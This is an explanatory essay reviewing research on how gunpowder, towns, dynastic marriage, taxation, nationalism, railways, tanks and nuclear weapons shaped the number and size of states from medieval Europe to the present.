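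The decline in the number of states since 1100 is by itself weak evidence about the effect of gunpowder, because guns hardly mattered for three of those centuries. The earliest maps may also miss some small lordships, because good records of them begin only around 1100. It matters more for the military theory that the typical state was still small at the end of the eighteenth century, after more than three centuries of siege guns.

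Abramson also examined which states disappeared. He used a survival model, of the kind that medical researchers use to compare patients' risk of death. In simplified form:

risk of disappearing = usual risk for a state of that age × size^δ

Abramson found that δ was positive, which means that larger states were in more danger. Bean's theory implies a negative δ. Among states that had lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. Abramson then let δ vary between fifty-year or hundred-year periods. It did not differ significantly from its average in any of them, so the military revolution apparently did not make small size more dangerous.

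His explanation is that small states were often rich enough to hire the soldiers they lacked. In the fourteenth century the della Scala family, lords of Verona, collected twice as much tax as the king of England. Venice's revenue in the fifteenth century was 60% higher than France's. Towns could also pool their forces, though not always effectively. In 1385 the Swabian league of southern German towns raised more than 12,000 infantry, but some forty town representatives had to approve its maneuvers. Three years later it lost a battle to a smaller army led by princes.

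### Towns and wheat

Abramson attributes the survival of small states to the growth of towns. In what he calls the core of Europe (Germany, the Low Countries and northern Italy), merchants had the money to resist kings and princes. The number of states there continued to rise after the early thirteenth century, and their typical size continued to fall. In the rest of Europe, the number of states leveled off and began to decline in the early fifteenth century, and their typical size began to grow in the early sixteenth.

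These dates do not rule out an effect of cannon. Outside the core, the number of states began to fall about when siege guns became effective against castle walls. Within the core, small states in the Low Countries and northern Italy had bastioned fortresses as well as rich towns. Germany had few such fortresses, so its extreme fragmentation is easier to explain by towns or politics than by fortification.

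Towns may have helped small states survive, but small independent states may also have been good for trade and so helped towns grow. To isolate the effect of towns, Abramson divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometers and used changes in climate. Wheat grows best at a certain temperature, and a square whose temperature moved closer to it could feed more townspeople. The climate changed for reasons unrelated to politics. If it affected the number of states only by making towns grow, the urban growth it explains can be used to estimate how towns affected the number of states.

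In this test, doubling a square's urban population added about 0.4 to 0.9 of a state, depending on the version of the model. The effect was larger when Abramson compared squares with the same number of towns, so it did not come only from towns becoming city-states. About 40% of the effect seems to have come through places with textile or metal industries, which he uses as a sign of a strong commercial class.

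The weak point is the assumption that climate mattered only through towns. Better harvests also gave rural lords more grain to tax and more men to arm, which might have helped them stay independent in regions with few townspeople. Abramson's result holds if such direct effects are no more than about a third as large as the effect of towns, and also when he controls for estimated income per head. He therefore has good evidence that towns helped to divide Europe, but his test does not measure weapons. Towns could have preserved small states in one region while guns eliminated them in another.

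### The same borders and 346 wars

In *War Did Make States* (2023), Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues objected that Abramson had measured the size of states without linking it to any wars. So they matched his maps, at five-year intervals from 1490 to 1790, with 346 interstate wars from the political scientist Peter Brecke's catalog of conflicts.

By Abramson's definition, Europe had 263 states in 1490 and 215 in 1790, a fall of only 18%. Over the same period, territorial concentration more than doubled, from 0.09 to 0.23.

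To find out how states gained land, Cederman and colleagues laid each map over the one before it. They classified a gain as war-related if one state took land from another during or just after a war in which the two fought on opposite sides. They classified any other gain from a state as peaceful, and put land that no state had held in a third category. The results differ considerably among four great powers.

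| Power | Main sources of growth, 1490–1790 |
|---|---|
| Prussia | A few early marriages, then mostly war from the mid-seventeenth century |
| France | Peaceful gains, such as Lorraine and Corsica, slightly larger than gains in war |
| Habsburg empire | Marriage and bargaining at first, then war, especially against the Ottomans |
| Russia | Mostly war from the mid-sixteenth century, plus steppe land that the maps show as unclaimed |

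They then compared every possible pair of states in every five-year period, which gave more than three million observations. The larger state in a pair tended to gain land from the smaller one, slowly in peacetime and much faster when the two were at war. States that had won land in earlier wars also gained more in later ones. This held even when they compared war and peace for the same pair, which rules out explanations based on fixed features of the two states, such as their location. Distance and rough terrain reduced the gains, as Boulding's gradient predicts.

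The results for individual countries were less clear. Across countries, past gains in war predicted further gains, but the effect was too small to distinguish from zero when Cederman and colleagues compared each country only with itself over time. Small states did not lose more land than large ones, partly because they had less to lose.

Cederman and colleagues confirmed Abramson's finding that large states were more likely to disappear overall. But when they separated war from peace, they found that large states were at greater risk only in peacetime, and that small states were much more likely to disappear in wartime. Many states ended through dynastic union, when one ruler inherited or married into another realm, and a model that treats such unions like conquests can hide the danger that war posed to small states.

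The method can count a gain of territory as peaceful even when force made it possible. In 1526 the king of Bohemia died in battle against the Ottomans, and the Bohemian nobles elected his Habsburg brother-in-law to replace him. The method would classify this as a peaceful gain because the Habsburgs had not fought Bohemia. It would also count Austria's 1772 seizure of Polish land as peaceful, because Austria fought no war of its own against the Poles. Cederman and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate the role of force, because weak states sometimes gave up land when a stronger one threatened them.

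### Cause and weapons

None of this proves that war caused large states to grow, because large states also started more wars. Cederman and colleagues accept that causation ran both ways, as Tilly's theory holds, and say that they cannot isolate a single cause. They found that peace treaties confirmed most of the wartime gains, which makes it unlikely that the wars and the transfers of territory merely coincided. But another factor could have made some states both more warlike and more successful. The main statistical controls cover each state's geography and age but not its tax revenue, and Gennaioli and Voth's battle data suggest that revenue mattered a great deal after 1650.

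The study also tests the effects of war, not of weapons. It counts a war won by Swiss pikemen in the 1490s the same way as one won by Prussian musketeers in the 1740s. The data do not show which states had siege guns or bastioned fortresses. When Cederman and colleagues repeated the analysis for each century from 1400, they found a link between war and expansion in every century, and it tended to grow stronger. Increasingly expensive weapons could explain this trend, but so could larger armies, better tax offices, or the advantage winners gained from earlier conquests.

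The study's data also leave out civil wars, and the maps rarely show a lord with one or two castles as a separate state. The study therefore misses most internal consolidation, where the evidence that cannon had an effect is strongest.

### How far both studies can be right

Most of the two papers' findings are compatible. Abramson is right that most European states were small in 1790 and that small states could survive. Cederman and colleagues are right that a few large states held much more of the land than in 1490 and gained much of it in war. By 1790, Europe resembled the invented region after its conquests, with fewer states, a larger mean size, a smaller typical state and higher concentration.

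They do disagree about the implications. Abramson concludes that scholars have exaggerated the role of war, but the size of the typical state cannot show this. The typical size would fall if enough German counts divided their lands among their sons, even while Prussia and Russia were conquering whole provinces. His results are better evidence against Bean's narrower claim that expensive weapons raised the minimum size at which a state could survive. Well over a hundred small states survived until the French Revolution, so if there was such a minimum, either it was low enough for them to meet or something other than their own armies protected them.

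The results also depend on which states researchers count. According to CDDRL's *What Counts as a State?* (2026), a report on a Stanford University seminar by the political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse, Europe appears to consolidate if city-states are left out and appears more fragmented if they are included. Including Russia or the Ottoman Empire makes states seem to grow over time. Grzymala-Busse concluded that the evidence does not clearly confirm either side.

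Russia has a large effect on concentration because the measure squares each state's share. The European part of present-day Russia covers almost two-fifths of the continent, and a state of that size contributes about 0.15. The Russian empire held most of this land by 1790, so it probably accounts for more than half of that year's figure of 0.23. It grew partly by taking land from steppe nomads, whom the maps do not treat as states although they had rulers and armies. A rise in concentration caused by Russian expansion on the steppe is weak evidence about whether cannon led to the loss of small states in Italy or Germany.

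But the disagreement is only partly about definitions. Cederman and colleagues found that removing Russia and Prussia made little difference to their comparison of pairs, and that using a different historical atlas gave broadly similar results. The evidence that war helped large states expand is therefore stronger than the evidence that Europe as a whole was consolidating.

### Marriage and inheritance

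Philip Gorski and Vivek Sharma argued in 2017 that the number of states fell mainly because of dynastic consolidation. As Cederman and colleagues summarize it, kings cared more about preserving and extending their family line than about conquest, and gained territory mostly as a side effect. When rulers divided their lands among several sons, states broke up, as Nassau did. Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits everything, kept states whole, and marriages between ruling families then joined them into larger unions. By Gorski and Sharma's count, the number of dynasties fell from twelve in 1300 to five in 1610.

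Cederman and colleagues reply that many royal marriages were terms of peace treaties, so they reflected the results of war. Provinces gained by marriage tended to keep their own laws and privileges, which limited how much the ruler could take from them for the next campaign. Distance and, after the Reformation, religion also restricted whom a ruler could marry.

The dynastic explanation is strongest for the beginning of the period. Concentration rose steeply in the early sixteenth century, when Charles V inherited Spain, the Low Countries and Austria from different grandparents. Abramson counts lands with a common ruler as one state, so this inheritance alone must have raised measured concentration considerably. War explains more of the later growth, including Prussia's expansion and the Habsburg gains from the Ottomans.

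### Popes against emperors

Military and dynastic explanations usually start with a Europe that was already divided. Grzymala-Busse (2023), in *Tilly Goes to Church*, argues that medieval popes deliberately helped divide it. The Holy Roman emperors of the Hohenstaufen family tried to control both northern Italy and Sicily, which would have left the pope's own territories surrounded. In response, popes excommunicated emperors, declared them deposed, paid for armies and called crusades against them. Innocent IV sold the right to invade Sicily to Henry III of England for £90,000. When Henry failed to pay, the papacy turned to a French prince, Charles of Anjou, whose victory helped end the Hohenstaufen line in 1268. While the emperors fought in Italy, German princes and Italian cities took over the powers of government and later refused to give them back. The kings of England and France, by contrast,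 were for long periods allies of the pope or of little concern to him, and could build central governments.

To test the argument, Grzymala-Busse divided western Christendom into squares of 100 by 100 km and counted the borders that crossed each one. Between 1000 and 1350, each additional papal conflict in a square was associated with about 0.14 to 0.18 more borders. She compared each square with itself over time, so permanent features such as mountains cannot explain the result. In the early modern period, the association disappears once she accounts for whether an area was Protestant.

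Wars between secular rulers were not associated with fewer borders in either period. This seems to contradict Cederman and colleagues, but the measures are very different. Grzymala-Busse recorded papal conflicts over five-year periods, but she measured secular war by whether any fighting took place nearby in the previous 150 years. The second measure is too broad to show whether a particular war led to an annexation. She also counted all borders alike. If France conquers a province from Spain, the border moves, but the number of borders may stay the same while France grows.

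She also tested primogeniture. It was associated with more fragmentation in the Middle Ages and had no clear effect in the early modern period. This counts against the simplest dynastic explanation, but it is weaker evidence against the importance of royal marriages, because the union of two large kingdoms removes borders only where they meet.

If Grzymala-Busse is right, the popes kept the empire weak, in effect balancing against it. Germany and Italy broke up in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries without any major change in weapons, although existing castles and town walls must have helped princes and cities defy the emperor.

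### Growth, distance and city-states

*Political Geography and Pre-Industrial Development* (Cervellati, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2019) presents an economic theory of both the breakup of medieval Europe and its later consolidation. In its model, a ruler's ability to tax and control people declines with distance from the capital, much like strength in Boulding's gradient. Medieval rulers took what they could and provided little in return. A town that governed itself could protect property and trade and so become richer, but it first had to pay for its independence.

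An invented example shows how growth could first divide a realm. Suppose self-government raises a town's output by 10%, and breaking away costs 30 near the capital but only 8 at the edge. When each town produces 50, independence adds only 5, which is less than the cost of leaving, so every town stays. When each produces 100, independence adds 10, so the towns at the edge become city-states while those near the capital stay.

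As the economy keeps growing, rulers also begin to gain from good government, because a prosperous country yields more tax. A large state can spread the cost of its army and officials over many towns. Eventually it can offer the same protection as a city-state with far more power, and it absorbs its small neighbors. Steady economic growth therefore first increases the number of states and then reduces it, even if weapons never change.

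Cervellati and colleagues compared the model with yearly maps of Europe from 1000 to 1850. The number of states rose and later fell, and city-states appeared roughly where the model predicts. Cities far from a capital tended to grow faster in the Middle Ages, but after 1600 cities near a capital did. The statistical analysis covers city growth rather than border changes, so it doesn't establish that rising output caused states to split or merge. The maps also show only the highest level of sovereignty, which leaves out many small states that Abramson includes.

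The 2023 revision, *An Economic Theory of the Evolution of the States System*, adds that wars became more frequent just before modern territorial states emerged. Richer states may therefore have absorbed others through war, in which case the economic and military explanations describe different parts of the same process.

### Taxes, walls and survival in Germany

*The Rise of Fiscal Capacity* (Cantoni, Mohr and Weigand, 2024) studies the territories of the Holy Roman Empire, including those that failed. From the sixteenth century, some princes set up a chamber, a permanent office of trained officials, to collect and manage their revenue. Territories with a chamber were more likely to survive, and they became larger and more compact.

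The 2021 draft by Cantoni and colleagues covers 625 territories, 39 of which are known to have created a chamber, and records who ruled each of 2,371 German cities in every year from 1400 to 1789. A century after creating a chamber, a territory held about 27% more cities than it otherwise would have. It put up military buildings at a rate two-thirds higher, and its risk of losing a city after an attack fell by more than 80%. Its princes also married their daughters into more powerful families, so better finances helped in dynastic politics as well as in war.

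Successful princes might have been more likely to create chambers in the first place, so Cantoni and colleagues used the taxes that the empire imposed for its wars against the Ottomans. The empire had fixed each territory's share in 1521, and the fighting took place far to the east of the territories in the study. Princes were more likely to create a chamber in the years after a tax demand, and the chambers that these demands encouraged had similar effects on survival and size. This is better evidence of cause than the comparisons of war and territory, but it identifies only the effect of tax administration. Money may have protected states partly by paying for the new fortifications, but the study does not separate this use from others.

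In *Crisis, State Capacity, and the Rise of Autocracy*, Bosshart and Weigand (2025) use secret military correspondence from the Thirty Years' War to find out where commanders had planned to send their troops. They estimate that exposure to the war increased rulers' fiscal and military power and helped them dismantle parliaments, but they do not study how large states became.

Mangini and Petroff's fortification data come closer to a test of military technology, but most of the later walls lack precise dates. The yearly record of German cities could support a better test if historians could add when each city rebuilt its walls and when each prince acquired siege guns.

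## Conscription, railways and tanks from 1790 to 1945

Most of the small states that had survived three centuries of siege guns disappeared within about twenty-five years of the French Revolution. In 1803, under pressure from France, the Holy Roman Empire dissolved 112 of its territories, including most of its free cities and nearly all the lands of its bishops, and gave them to larger princes. The empire itself ended three years later. The German Confederation that replaced it in 1815 had 39 members. Cederman and colleagues measured territorial concentration, the chance that two random points in Europe lie in the same state, using a different historical atlas for the years after 1790. They found that it rose sharply during Napoleon's wars and stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century.

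The French victories behind these changes owed much to conscription. In August 1793, with enemy armies on several frontiers, the revolutionary government issued the *levée en masse*, a decree that made the whole nation liable for service and called up unmarried men aged 18 to 25. A year later France had about 750,000 soldiers, almost twice as many as Louis XIV had at his peak.

Conscription made military power depend more on population, which put small, rich states such as the Dutch Republic at a disadvantage. In the early eighteenth century, when the Dutch could still hire enough men from abroad, France had only about four soldiers for every Dutch one. If each state had instead drafted 3% of its people in 1794, France, with about 28 million people, would have had 840,000 soldiers, and the Dutch, with about two million, would have had 60,000, a ratio of fourteen to one. French troops overran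 the republic that winter, though they also had help from Dutch revolutionaries and from a hard frost that froze the rivers protecting it.

Conscripts could also fight farther from home. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, points out that eighteenth-century armies depended on supplies from the rear because soldiers tended to desert when they foraged for food. French conscripts were more loyal, so their generals could let them forage. Their armies were also large enough to leave some men watching a border fortress while the rest marched past.

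This lead lasted about twenty years. Napoleon crushed Prussia in 1806 and took about half its territory. But by 1813 the Prussians had copied enough of his methods to raise some 280,000 men from about five million people, and they helped to defeat him at Leipzig that year. After 1815 most governments went back to smaller armies because, in Van Evera's view, mass armies required and encouraged popular government. The small German states were not restored, however, because the larger princes wanted to keep what they had gained and the peacemakers at Vienna let them.

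### Railways and the telegraph

A marching army covered perhaps 20 kilometers a day, while a troop train could cover several hundred. In 1866 Prussia used five railway lines to bring nearly 200,000 men to its southern frontier in three weeks. Austria had one line to the front and needed about twice as long. The Prussian chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, directed three armies by telegraph from Berlin for the first two weeks of the war. The armies advanced by separate routes, which prevented congestion on the roads, and came together on the battlefield of Königgrätz.

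Railways reduced the loss of strength with distance mainly on an army's own side of the border. Beyond the last working station, soldiers still walked and horses still pulled the wagons. In the invented example from earlier, state A has a strength of 100, loses 0.1 per kilometer and can conquer state B, with a strength of 60, from up to 400 km away. If the first 300 km of the route lie in A's own territory and trains cut the loss there to 0.01 per kilometer, A loses only 3 before the border. It can then lose another 37 over the next 370 km, so its reach grows to 670 km.

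But B can also use trains to rush men to whatever point A attacks, and it can tear up the track as it retreats so that A cannot use it. Railways therefore favored whichever side mobilized faster at the start of a war, and favored the defender once the fighting had moved into its own country.

### Germany and Italy

Prussia fought Denmark in 1864 with Austria as an ally, then fought Austria in 1866 and France in 1870 and 1871. After the war with Austria, it annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and Frankfurt. During the war with France, the southern German states agreed to join a German empire under the Prussian king.

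Prussia's trained reserves and railway planning explain this run of victories better than its guns do. In both 1866 and 1870 it had a large trained reserve and a staff that had planned how to move it by rail. With about 19 million people in 1866, it could put as many men on the decisive battlefield as Austria, which had nearly twice its population but drafted and trained fewer of its men. The Prussians also had a breech-loading rifle in that war, which a man could reload lying down, several times as fast as the Austrians could reload their muzzle-loaders. In 1870, however, the French had the better rifle, with about twice the range, while the Prussians had the better artillery.

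Van Evera attributes Prussia's expansion mostly to diplomacy. He thinks that changes in weapons between 1856 and 1871 helped both attackers and defenders, but that states almost stopped joining forces against expanding powers. Britain had lost interest in the continent, and Russia resented the peace terms Britain had imposed after the Crimean War. Both stayed neutral when Prussia fought Austria in 1866, as did France, which expected a long war that would exhaust both sides. Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, ended the war early partly because he feared that France or Russia would step in. In 1875, when Germany seemed ready to attack France again, Britain and Russia warned it not to. Weapons had hardly changed since 1870, so this is good evidence that other states' willingness to intervene limited German expansion.

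Nationalism without an army had already failed to unite Germany in 1849, when the Prussian king refused the German crown offered by an elected national parliament in Frankfurt. Nationalism also did not make the German states submit willingly to Prussia, since most of the larger ones fought on Austria's side in 1866. It mattered more after Prussia's victory. Saxon soldiers who had fought against Prussia in that war fought beside it four years later.

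Nationalism mattered more in Italy, and Piedmont, the state that led the unification, did less of the fighting. France won most of the battles that took Lombardy from Austria in 1859. The next year Giuseppe Garibaldi landed in Sicily with about a thousand volunteers, many carrying obsolete muskets, to fight a kingdom with perhaps 100,000 soldiers. Sicilians rose in support, the king's officers lost heart or changed sides, and Garibaldi entered Naples within four months. In 1866 Italy lost its main battles but gained Venice because its ally Prussia had won. It took Rome in 1870, after the French garrison left to fight Prussia.

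Not all southern Italians wanted the new Italian state. By the mid-1860s it needed about 100,000 soldiers to put down revolts and banditry in the south. National feeling therefore explains the collapse of the old southern kingdom better than it explains obedience to the new state.

Cederman, Girardin and colleagues (2025), in *Nationalism and the Transformation of the State*, count about sixty states in Europe in 1816 and about twenty in 1914. One of the book's chapters, *Nationalism and the Puzzle of Reversing State Size*, reports that states were more likely to expand when their dominant ethnic group also lived across the border, and more likely to break up when their own population was ethnically divided. This helps explain why Prussia could absorb Hanover more easily than Austria could hold Lombardy. War still mattered. When Cederman and colleagues repeated their comparison of pairs of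 states for 1790 to 1915, they again found a strong link between war and expansion.

### Why quicker wars were rarer

The wars of German unification were short, like most European wars of the period. Fearon used the political scientist Jack Levy's list of wars to compare the century before 1914 with the period before the French Revolution.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power, per year | 0.22 | 0.18 |
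| Wars with great powers on both sides, per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length of a war involving a great power | 4 years | about 10 months |
| Average battle deaths among the great powers, per war | 152,000 | 39,000 |

Fearon's explanation for why states fought less when offense was stronger is that decisive wars are riskier. Suppose that two equal states are fighting over a region, and that each would much rather avoid losing everything than gain everything. In Fearon's example, a state values its share of the region at the square root of that share. When war can only end in total victory or total defeat, with even chances, its value is:

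½ × √1 + ½ × √0 = 0.5

A guaranteed 25% share is worth the same, because √0.25 = 0.5. Each state would therefore accept any peaceful division that gives it at least a quarter. If a stalemate that leaves each state with half the region is a third equally likely result, the value of war rises to 0.57 and each state demands at least 32%. The range of peaceful divisions that both states would accept is therefore wider when war is more decisive.

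Rulers had more to lose in war after 1800. Fearon notes that between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost his throne to a foreign enemy or a revolt after a war. He cites a study finding that from 1815 to 1975, governments that started and lost a war fell violently 44% of the time. States also seem to have chosen their wars more carefully, since great powers won slightly more than half the wars they started before 1800 and 74% of those they started in the nineteenth century.

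Van Evera calls the argument logically sound but objects that very few leaders on record gave easy conquest as a reason for caution. Fearon himself thinks the Revolution also made rulers more answerable to their subjects, which could have had the same effect without any change in armies. If his argument about offense is even partly right, a stronger offense has opposite effects on the size of polities, because each war can transfer more territory but states fight fewer wars.

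### Steamships, quinine and machine guns

The great powers were less cautious overseas. Fearon points out that a defeat there carried no risk of an enemy army reaching London or Paris. Britain, France and Russia fought more wars after 1815 than any other states, mostly on the edges of their empires.

Before the 1850s, disease protected much of tropical Africa from Europeans. A British expedition up the Niger in 1841 lost about a third of its European members, mainly to fever. In 1854 the ship's surgeon William Baikie took a steamship up the same river, gave the Europeans regular doses of quinine against malaria, and lost none of them. Steamships could also carry troops and guns upstream. With quinine and steamships, a European force could therefore reach the interior with much more of its strength intact.

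Breech-loading rifles and machine guns then gave small forces a huge advantage in battle. Hiram Maxim's machine gun, invented in 1884, could fire about 600 rounds a minute. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with Maxim guns, artillery and modern rifles killed about 11,000 men and lost 48. A railway that its engineers had built across the desert helped the army reach the area. By 1914 European states ruled all of Africa except Liberia and Ethiopia.

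Ethiopia's survival suggests that European armies had an advantage in Africa because their weapons were better than their opponents', rather than because those weapons favored attack. Emperor Menelik II had bought tens of thousands of modern rifles, and in 1896 his army of about 100,000 destroyed an Italian force less than a fifth its size at Adwa. In 1890, European governments had agreed to restrict the sale of modern guns in much of Africa, which helped preserve their lead elsewhere.

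Weapons explain the extent of European conquest better than they explain the size of individual colonies. *On the size and shape of African states* finds that colonial rulers combined thinly populated areas into unusually large colonies, and that areas with more trade before colonization ended up in smaller ones. Population density and precolonial trade account for most of the variation in the size of African states.

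### The average state worldwide

In *The Incredible Shrinking State*, Lake and O'Mahony (2004) found that the average area of the world's states nearly doubled between 1816 and 1876 and then shrank over the twentieth century. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing number of federal democracies, which tend to be large, and the fall to the growing number of unitary democracies, which tend to be small. Economies of scale in government may have favored large federations in the nineteenth century. Later, freer trade gave small states access to foreign markets, so they needed less territory. Lake and O'Mahony add that no single factor explains the whole trend.

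Their figures leave out colonies, so they omit the largest conquests of the late nineteenth century. By 1900 the British empire alone covered more than a fifth of the world's land. Consolidation continued for decades after 1876 if one counts all the territory a government ruled by force.

The size of states may also affect whether they go to war. In a later chapter, *Territory and war* (2006), Lake and O'Mahony argue that territory became more valuable as states grew, which gave states more reason to fight over it. They find relatively strong support for this in the record of wars between states.

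### The trenches of 1914

By 1914 most European generals expected another short war that a bold attack would decide. *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (Van Evera, 1984) collects many of their statements. The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove that faster-firing guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If each fires ten times a minute, the margin grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch ignored that the defenders can lie in a trench while the attackers have to cross open ground.

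The American Civil War and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905 had already shown how hard it was to attack entrenched men with modern rifles. In France the defenders also had machine guns, barbed wire and quick-firing artillery. After the first months, trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland. Mass armies had once helped attackers go around fortresses. But as Van Evera notes in the 1998 article, they were now large enough to cover a whole frontier, so nobody could go around them.

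An attacker could still capture the first trenches, but his men then had to advance on foot over broken ground, out of contact with their own artillery, while trains brought up the defender's reserves. On July 1, 1916, the first day of the battle of the Somme, the British army had about 57,000 men killed, wounded or missing. It advanced about ten kilometers in the four and a half months of the battle.

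Van Evera argues that the false belief that attackers had the advantage helped to cause the First World War. Germany wanted to strike before Russia grew stronger, and each army feared being slow to mobilize. The political scientist Keir Lieber replied in 2007 that German planners knew a long war was likely and chose to fight anyway. They disagree about what the generals believed, but trench warfare left little doubt that defense was stronger than most generals had said in public.

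### The empires that broke up

After four years of strong defense, the Russian, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires collapsed. Concentration in Europe fell from above 0.3 to about 0.22 between the wars. The new states did not win their independence by holding trenches against imperial armies, although the pattern looks like the old rule at work. In October 1918 a national committee took over the government in Prague almost without a fight, and Hungary's new leaders called their soldiers home while Austria-Hungary was losing its last battle in Italy.

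Defeat, hunger and nationalism broke up Austria-Hungary. Strong defense contributed indirectly, by making the war long enough to exhaust the governments fighting it. Long, indecisive wars made states stronger in Dingxin Zhao's account of ancient China, but they weakened empires whose peoples already wanted states of their own. Cederman and colleagues attribute part of that wish to the empires' efforts to modernize. Governments in western Europe had mostly assimilated their minorities, while similar attempts farther east often provoked revolt.

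Russia shows how little weapons determined the size of a state. The Bolsheviks lost most of the empire's borderlands in 1918 but had recovered Ukraine, the Caucasus and most of central Asia by the early 1920s. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states stayed independent, several of them with foreign help. All these wars took place within a few years of each other, and the armies used much the same guns.

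### Tanks, aircraft and radio

In May 1940 German tanks crossed the river Meuse at Sedan and reached the English Channel a week later. France signed an armistice after six weeks of fighting. Tanks could cross trenches and barbed wire and advance further before the defender's reserves arrived. Aircraft replaced heavy guns that could not keep up, and radio let commanders redirect tanks and aircraft while they were moving. France and Britain had more tanks than Germany, but many French tanks had no radio, and the French army had spread much of its armor among the infantry.

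Much of Germany's success in 1940 came from its lead in using tanks, as Fearon suspected. Historians often cite the contrast between 1914 and 1940 as proof that the balance had swung from defense to offense, but Fearon points out that analysts usually thought defense had the advantage in central Europe in the 1970s and 1980s, when both sides had thousands of tanks. The Soviet army had already caught up by July 1943, when it stopped a German tank offensive at Kursk with minefields, anti-tank guns and armored reserves. The Germans advanced no more than about 35 km.

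Politics also helped Hitler expand. Van Evera notes that Austria-Hungary would probably have opposed German expansion, while the small states that replaced it tended to give in. Britain sent only four divisions to France in 1939, to join 84 French divisions against 103 German ones. The Soviet Union and the western powers did not cooperate until Germany had attacked them both. Concentration in Europe reached its highest recorded level, about 0.37, during the war. It fell as the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain, which together had far more people and factories than Germany, retook the territory Germany had conquered.

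## Nuclear weapons and the growing number of states

The number of independent states has grown from about seventy at the end of the Second World War to more than 190 today, although several famous scientists and writers expected nuclear weapons to end the independent state. They came to this view after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one bomb each in August 1945. They argued that people had accepted rulers partly in return for protection, and that no army could now protect a city from a single aircraft, so states would have to unite or perish.

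### The forecasts of 1945

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell began *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) three days after Hiroshima, and argued in it that "either war or civilization must end." He wanted an international authority to control all uranium and to have the sole right to make bombs, with its own army to guard them, but he expected Washington and Moscow to refuse. He saw a less attractive possibility in which the United States would use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to make other countries disarm or join an alliance under its leadership, fighting one or two short wars if necessary. Perkins concludes in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that Russell did publicly support a form of preventive war in the early postwar years.

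Russell also described how the bomb could fragment the world. A war in which both sides used it would destroy cities, governments and communications, and leave small farming communities like those of the Dark Ages. None of them would have the resources to build another bomb.

The physicist Albert Einstein proposed a world government founded by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Under the plan in *Control of Atomic Bomb*, a newspaper reprint of an *Atlantic Monthly* article, the three powers would hand over all their military strength to this government. One person from each country would negotiate the constitution, and the Soviet Union would write the first draft, to reduce its distrust. Smaller nations could join or stay out. If the powers could not agree, Einstein expected war to continue until one of them dominated the rest. In a 1947 article quoted in The Dish's *Einstein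 Writes* (2008), he called world government "certain to come in time" and questioned only how much sacrifice it would require.

Many of the scientists who had built the bomb agreed. The Federation of American Scientists' *One World or None*, a 1946 collection of essays by Einstein, Niels Bohr, Robert Oppenheimer and others, sold 100,000 copies. *Revisiting One World or None* (Oelrich 2007), the introduction to a later edition, summarizes their reasoning. Any technically advanced country could make the bomb, so there was no secret to keep, and no defense would ever be good enough. Shooting down 90 of 100 bombers would defeat a raid with ordinary explosives, but if the bombers carried atomic bombs, the remaining ten could still destroy ten cities.

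Four scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium, wrote to 154 public figures for advice on creating a world government. More than 100 replied, according to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World*. The scientists wanted every nation to give up its army and its power to declare war.

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, the English novelist George Orwell predicted that two or three "monstrous super-states" would divide the world, rather than a single state ruling it. The bomb was so hard to make that only three or four countries seemed able to do it. Orwell thought that cheap, simple weapons such as rifles gave ordinary people and small nations a chance, while expensive ones such as tanks and battleships favored despotism. Quigley later drew a similar distinction between amateur and specialist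 weapons. By Orwell's count, five states could wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945. He expected the super-states to be unable to conquer one another and to live in a permanent "cold war," threatening only people who could not retaliate. He added that if the bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle, it might have ended national sovereignty instead.

### Herz and the hard shell

The political scientist John Herz argued that gunpowder had ended the independence of castles and walled towns, and that larger states had then protected their people behind fortified frontiers. He called this protection the state's "hard shell." He took from Leibniz the idea that a ruler is sovereign if he can compel his subjects and nobody can compel him except by war. Herz thought blockade, propaganda and bombing had already cracked the shell, and that nuclear weapons bypassed it (Stirk 2005, *John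 H. Herz*). He therefore doubted whether the nation-state still functioned as the "basic protective unit" (Herz 1957, *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State*).

Herz also noticed that the League of Nations had rejected Liechtenstein because it could not defend itself, while the United Nations hardly asked new members about their defenses. He took this as a sign of the decline of collective security, in which all states defend any victim of attack. Liechtenstein, which has had no army since 1868, joined the United Nations in 1990.

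### The count since 1945

Membership of the United Nations is a rough guide to the number of states. The 1945 figure is too low, because it leaves out the countries defeated in the Second World War and several neutral ones.

| Year | Members of the United Nations |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 51 |
| 1960 | 99 |
| 1970 | 127 |
| 1980 | 154 |
| 1990 | 159 |
| 2000 | 189 |
| 2011 | 193 |

The United Nations still had 193 member states in late 2026. Most of the increase before 1980 came from the end of the European colonial empires, and most of the increase in the 1990s came from the breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Cederman and colleagues estimate that territorial concentration in Europe fell from 0.26 during the Cold War to 0.17 after those two breakups. Europe had not been so fragmented since the early seventeenth century.

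The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell's 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that Orwell did not foresee what would happen when a super-state collapsed. The Soviet Union had roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads when it broke into fifteen states in 1991. The warheads could deter an invasion but could not keep Lithuania or Ukraine in the union. France tested its first bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960 and conceded Algeria's independence two years later. Cannon had helped kings subdue their own lords, but a government cannot use nuclear weapons to hold on to a province.

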